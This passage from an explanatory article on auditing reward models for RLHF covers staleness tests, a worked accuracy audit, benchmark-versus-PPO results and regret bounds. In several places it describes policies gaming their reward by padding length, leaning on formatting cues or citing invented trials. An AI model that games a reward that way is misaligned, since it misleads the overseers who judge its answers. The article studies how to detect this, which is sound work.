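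Making the same edits to both old and current answers helps to separate the two failures. If headings raise the score equally in both, the reward model has always scored them higher and the policy has come to use them more. If headings raise the score only in current answers, the reward model is probably extrapolating badly.

The test requires edits that leave the content unchanged, so it can't be used for every error. For example, deleting an invented trial changes what the answer claims. Testers also find only the cues they think to look for.

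### Labelling successive checkpoints to detect staleness

To test for staleness, developers sample pairs of answers from several checkpoints (copies of the policy saved during training) and collect new labels on them. The same people should judge all these pairs and some of the original pairs, in mixed order. If the reward model predicts the new labels on the original pairs as well as before, but falls further below the ceiling set by labeller disagreement at each later checkpoint, people's standards have probably stayed the same while the policy's answers have become harder for the reward model to judge.

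Pairs of answers from late in the policy's training may be harder to judge only because the two answers are closer in quality. Comparing late answers with early answers to the same prompts helps rule this out. If the reward model prefers the late answer on 95% of prompts and people prefer it on 45%, small differences in quality can't explain the gap.

The answers need to come from late in training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy may be misleading when the current policy's answers differ substantially from those in the benchmark. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024), tests built from the starting policy's answers did not consistently predict the results of training better than tests built from other models' answers.

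Accuracy on checkpoint labels falls whether the cause is a newly common cue or other unfamiliar content, so developers need to combine these labels with edits to tell the two apart.

### A worked audit

In a hypothetical example, a developer measures how often a reward model predicts individual labels, first on pairs of responses like those the model was trained on and then on pairs from the current policy.

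| Pairs | Accuracy | Ceiling | Shortfall | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 76% | 80% | 4 points | 93% |
| Current | 59% | 78% | 19 points | 66% |
| Current, matched for length | 64% | 78% (assumed) | 14 points | 75% |

The last column estimates how often the reward model picks the answer that most people prefer. It assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to labellers' departures from the majority:

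```
accuracy = agreement × ceiling + (1 − agreement) × (1 − ceiling)
```

Accuracy has fallen by 17 points. The ceiling has fallen by 2, so disagreement accounts for about 2 points. Matching the answers' lengths recovers another 5. The remaining 10 points could come from other cues, unfamiliar content or answers that are closer in quality. The 4-point shortfall on old pairs existed before the policy changed, so it needs a separate explanation.

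Length may explain more than 5 points of the fall, because it may have been a useful guide on the old pairs. Suppose matching lengths on those pairs lowers accuracy from 76% to 73%. In that case, length used to raise accuracy by 3 points and now lowers it by 5, so it accounts for 8 points of the fall and leaves 7 unexplained. These 8 points are also a form of staleness, since the reward model relied on length before the policy learned to pad its answers.

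Matching answers by length also changes which pairs are in the test. Answers of equal length may be harder to tell apart, so the developer should measure the ceiling for matched pairs separately. If that ceiling is 74%, the shortfall on matched pairs is 10 points instead of 14, and the unexplained part of the original calculation shrinks from 10 points to 6.

The ceiling is the largest uncertainty. The 78% estimate was calculated from two labellers agreeing on 66% of current pairs, on the assumption that all pairs are equally hard. People would also agree 66% of the time if they were unanimous on 31% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. The ceiling would then be 66%, and disagreement could explain 14 of the 17 points. The reward model would still be right on 79% of the unanimous pairs. (The old pairs can't be divided this way, because their ceiling would be 68% and the reward model scored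 76%.) Five labels per pair would help distinguish the two cases. All five would match on about 29% of pairs if all pairs are equally hard, and on about 36% if some are unanimous and the rest evenly split.

The sample also has to be large enough. With 500 pairs in each group, the 95% margin of error on the 5-point gain from matching is about 6 points, so the gain could be due to chance. With 2,000 pairs, the margin is about 3 points.

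The developer can investigate the unexplained part by refitting a copy of the reward model on some current pairs and testing it on others. If accuracy recovers, the original model probably lacked relevant examples. If it doesn't, the cause is more likely to be the labels or the model's capacity.

### Do benchmarks predict the trained policy's quality?

An audit like this needs thousands of new labels, so developers often choose a reward model by its score on a published benchmark. These scores can predict the results of best-of-n sampling well, but they predict the results of reinforcement learning less reliably.

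*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses. In most of the benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, scores correlated at 0.87 with performance after best-of-16 sampling. The study also used 17 reward models to train the policy Tulu 3 8B SFT, using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on the tests used for PPO. The table shows four of the 17 reward models.

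| Reward model | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on two data sets | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Built on Tulu, three passes at a high learning rate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The last two columns use different sets of tasks, so results can only be compared within a column. The reward model with the highest benchmark score gave the best result in best-of-16 sampling but almost no improvement with PPO. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in lineage. Llama Instruct and Tulu start from the same base model but received different later training. All three reward models built on Llama Instruct did poorly with PPO. Two built on Tulu but trained only on prompts from another source also did worse than the matched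 models, though not as badly as the three built on Llama Instruct.

The cause of the lineage effect is unclear. Reward models slightly favoured answers from their own base model or its relatives. But the Llama-based models chose well among Tulu's initial answers in best-of-16 sampling, so they could judge the policy's answers before PPO. The trouble must come from something that PPO adds, perhaps the new answers it produces or the way it uses the size of the scores. Labelling answers from successive checkpoints would help to distinguish these explanations.

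Nine matched reward models had benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.7, but their PPO results ranged only from 59.5 to 60.7. Malik and colleagues note that Ivison and colleagues also reported in 2024 that reward models of different accuracy did about equally well in PPO. However, the nine PPO results come from the best checkpoint over several training settings, so the policies could still have differed in how soon they began to decline. The benchmark did identify very poor reward models.

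*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of its time, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse policies after training.

### Why equal accuracy can lead to different policies

Wen and colleagues created ten reward models by reversing different shares of their training labels. Each served as the gold model for the other nine. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and the resulting policy's performance was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO, but proxies with similar accuracy still led to quite different results. Since the reward models differed by design only in their label noise, the experiment may overstate how useful accuracy is when models also differ in lineage or in the cues they favour.

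If a reward model's errors were pure noise, accuracy would determine how much of a rise in reward is real. With independent normal noise, the real fraction is s, the share of the variance in scores that comes from the true reward, and

```
accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√s) / π
```

Here accuracy means agreement with the true ranking, not with individual labels. An accuracy of 60% gives s = 0.10, 75% gives 0.50 and 90% gives 0.90. Wen and colleagues compared this relationship with their best-of-n results and found outliers. As n increased, the gold score hardly fell with one gold model but declined noticeably with another for nearly all the proxies. Pure noise of this kind can't cause a decline, so a falling gold score is evidence of some other error.

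Some errors can help training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) simulated a policy choosing among a best answer worth 1, a mediocre one worth 0.8 and others worth −1. When the mediocre answer was initially more likely than the best one, the policy first concentrated on it and was slow to shift to the best one. Wrongly scoring the mediocre answer at −1 let the policy reach the best answer sooner, though this score would count as an error on a benchmark.

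Another measure of accuracy ignores a mistake if all the rejected answers score below the policy's average, since training is unlikely to favour those answers. In an experiment that trained four language models with 13 reward models each, this measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

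Lai and colleagues checked whether reward models chose an answer for the right reason. Their reward models write an explanation before choosing. In one example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the reward model correctly chooses the sympathetic reply, but its explanation praises the reply's bullet points. Two of the reward models had almost equal accuracy on the HelpSteer3 benchmark, 74.1% and 74.7%, but the policy trained with the first improved and the policy trained with the second collapsed. The explanation missed the decisive reason in 40.0% of the first model's correct choices and 59.0% of the second's.

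Across the policies in the study, ordinary accuracy on three benchmarks correlated with policy quality at only 0.22 to 0.38. Counting a choice as correct only if the explanation was also sound raised the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.96. However, this difference depends heavily on the policy that collapsed. For the six other trained policies, whose scores the paper lists, ordinary accuracy correlates with average quality at 0.65 to 0.81 and the stricter measure at 0.81 to 0.92. The stricter measure still correlates more strongly, but six policies are too few to show by how much. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reward models' explanations matched them, and a written explanation may not show what determined a reward model's choice.

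*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for individual users' preferences, claims that its scores correlate much more strongly with both best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do. A developer with a different kind of task would still need to check whether that holds for it.

### Low error does not guarantee low regret

Regret is the true reward a policy loses compared with the best policy available. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) gives its main result in its subtitle, "Low training error does not guarantee low regret". A made-up example with one prompt shows why.

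Suppose the best answer is worth 1, and a reward model scores every answer correctly except for one bad answer, which is worth 0 but scores 1.01. If that answer makes up 1 in 10,000 of the training examples, the mean squared error is only about 0.0001. But a policy that always picks the highest-scoring answer chooses the bad one and gets 0 instead of 1. Making the bad answer rarer in the data lowers the training error without changing which answer the policy picks.

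A KL penalty doesn't necessarily prevent this, because the training data may come from other models. Suppose the reference policy produces the bad answer 5% of the time, the best answer 5% of the time and answers worth 0.5 the other 90%. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy produces the bad answer about 50% of the time. Its average true reward is 0.48, slightly below the reference policy's 0.50. With an exact reward model, the average would be 0.95.

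If the data covers every answer well, low average error is enough to ensure that the reward model's highest-scoring answer is close to the best one. When each answer makes up at least a share p of the data, no single error can exceed √(mean squared error / p). With a mean squared error of 0.0001 and p = 1%, no error exceeds 0.1, so the true reward of the highest-scoring answer is at most 0.2 below that of the best answer. But a language model can write so many different answers that most make up far less than 1% of the data, and the limit on the error becomes too loose to be useful.

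Shang and colleagues prove a more reassuring result for errors on answers that the policy itself rarely writes at first. In their simplified model, training on the flawed reward gives nearly the same policy as training on the true one, provided that the initial probability of the misjudged answers is at most

```
2ε / (Δ × exp(10 B² T))
```

Here ε is the permitted difference between the two policies, Δ is the largest error, B is the largest size of an answer's numerical description, and T is the training time. With ε = 0.05 and the other values set to 1, the misjudged answers can have a total probability of about 5 in a million. Doubling the training time reduces this to about 2 in 10 billion. The result helps explain why some errors do no harm in a short run, but it gives little assurance about a long one.

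### Cheaper warning signs

Developers can score the same answers with several reward models, known as an ensemble, and see where they disagree. Models that agree on familiar answers may score unfamiliar ones differently. In the rubric experiments, a panel of outside judges exposed GPT-4o-mini's errors in this way. But an ensemble can't reveal an error that all its members make, such as one from a shared rubric.

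Gehrmann gives an example of how often two judges can make the same errors. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether summaries were supported by their source articles. They agreed with each other 89% of the time, although language models in this test matched human labels only 70% to 74% of the time. Two judges of that accuracy with independent errors would agree only about 60% of the time. The figures imply that both models contradicted the human label on 20% to 25% of summaries, while checking for disagreement between them would have flagged only 11%. Some of those labels were probably wrong, because human raters agreed with one another only 73% of the time. But a smaller model trained for the task matched the labels better, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain all of the mismatch between the two models and the labels.

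**The distribution of scores.** Shang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that optimisation slows down when a policy's answers to a prompt all get nearly the same score. Such scores could mean that the reward model no longer distinguishes good answers from bad, or that the answers really are equally good. A wide spread can also be misleading, for example when half the answers gain 2 points for citing an invented trial. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, calibration error, which measures whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, correlated only weakly with policy performance (0.17 for best-of-n sampling and 0.06 for PPO).

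A large KL divergence can accompany a decline, as it did in the first round of the AlpacaFarm experiments, but no single limit works in every setting. Over the same range of divergence, one of Wen and colleagues' two gold models showed a clear decline and the other showed hardly any. For rubric-based rewards, the self-internalisation gap can be a more direct sign.

**Length and other measurable habits.** *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. With the smallest, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers. With the largest, length was much more stable, and results were the best on a chat benchmark that adjusts for style. Rising length is a good reason to run the editing test. Stable or falling length is only weak evidence against reliance on presentation cues, because the policy may have switched to another cue, as in Lamparth and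 colleagues' experiment with a length penalty.
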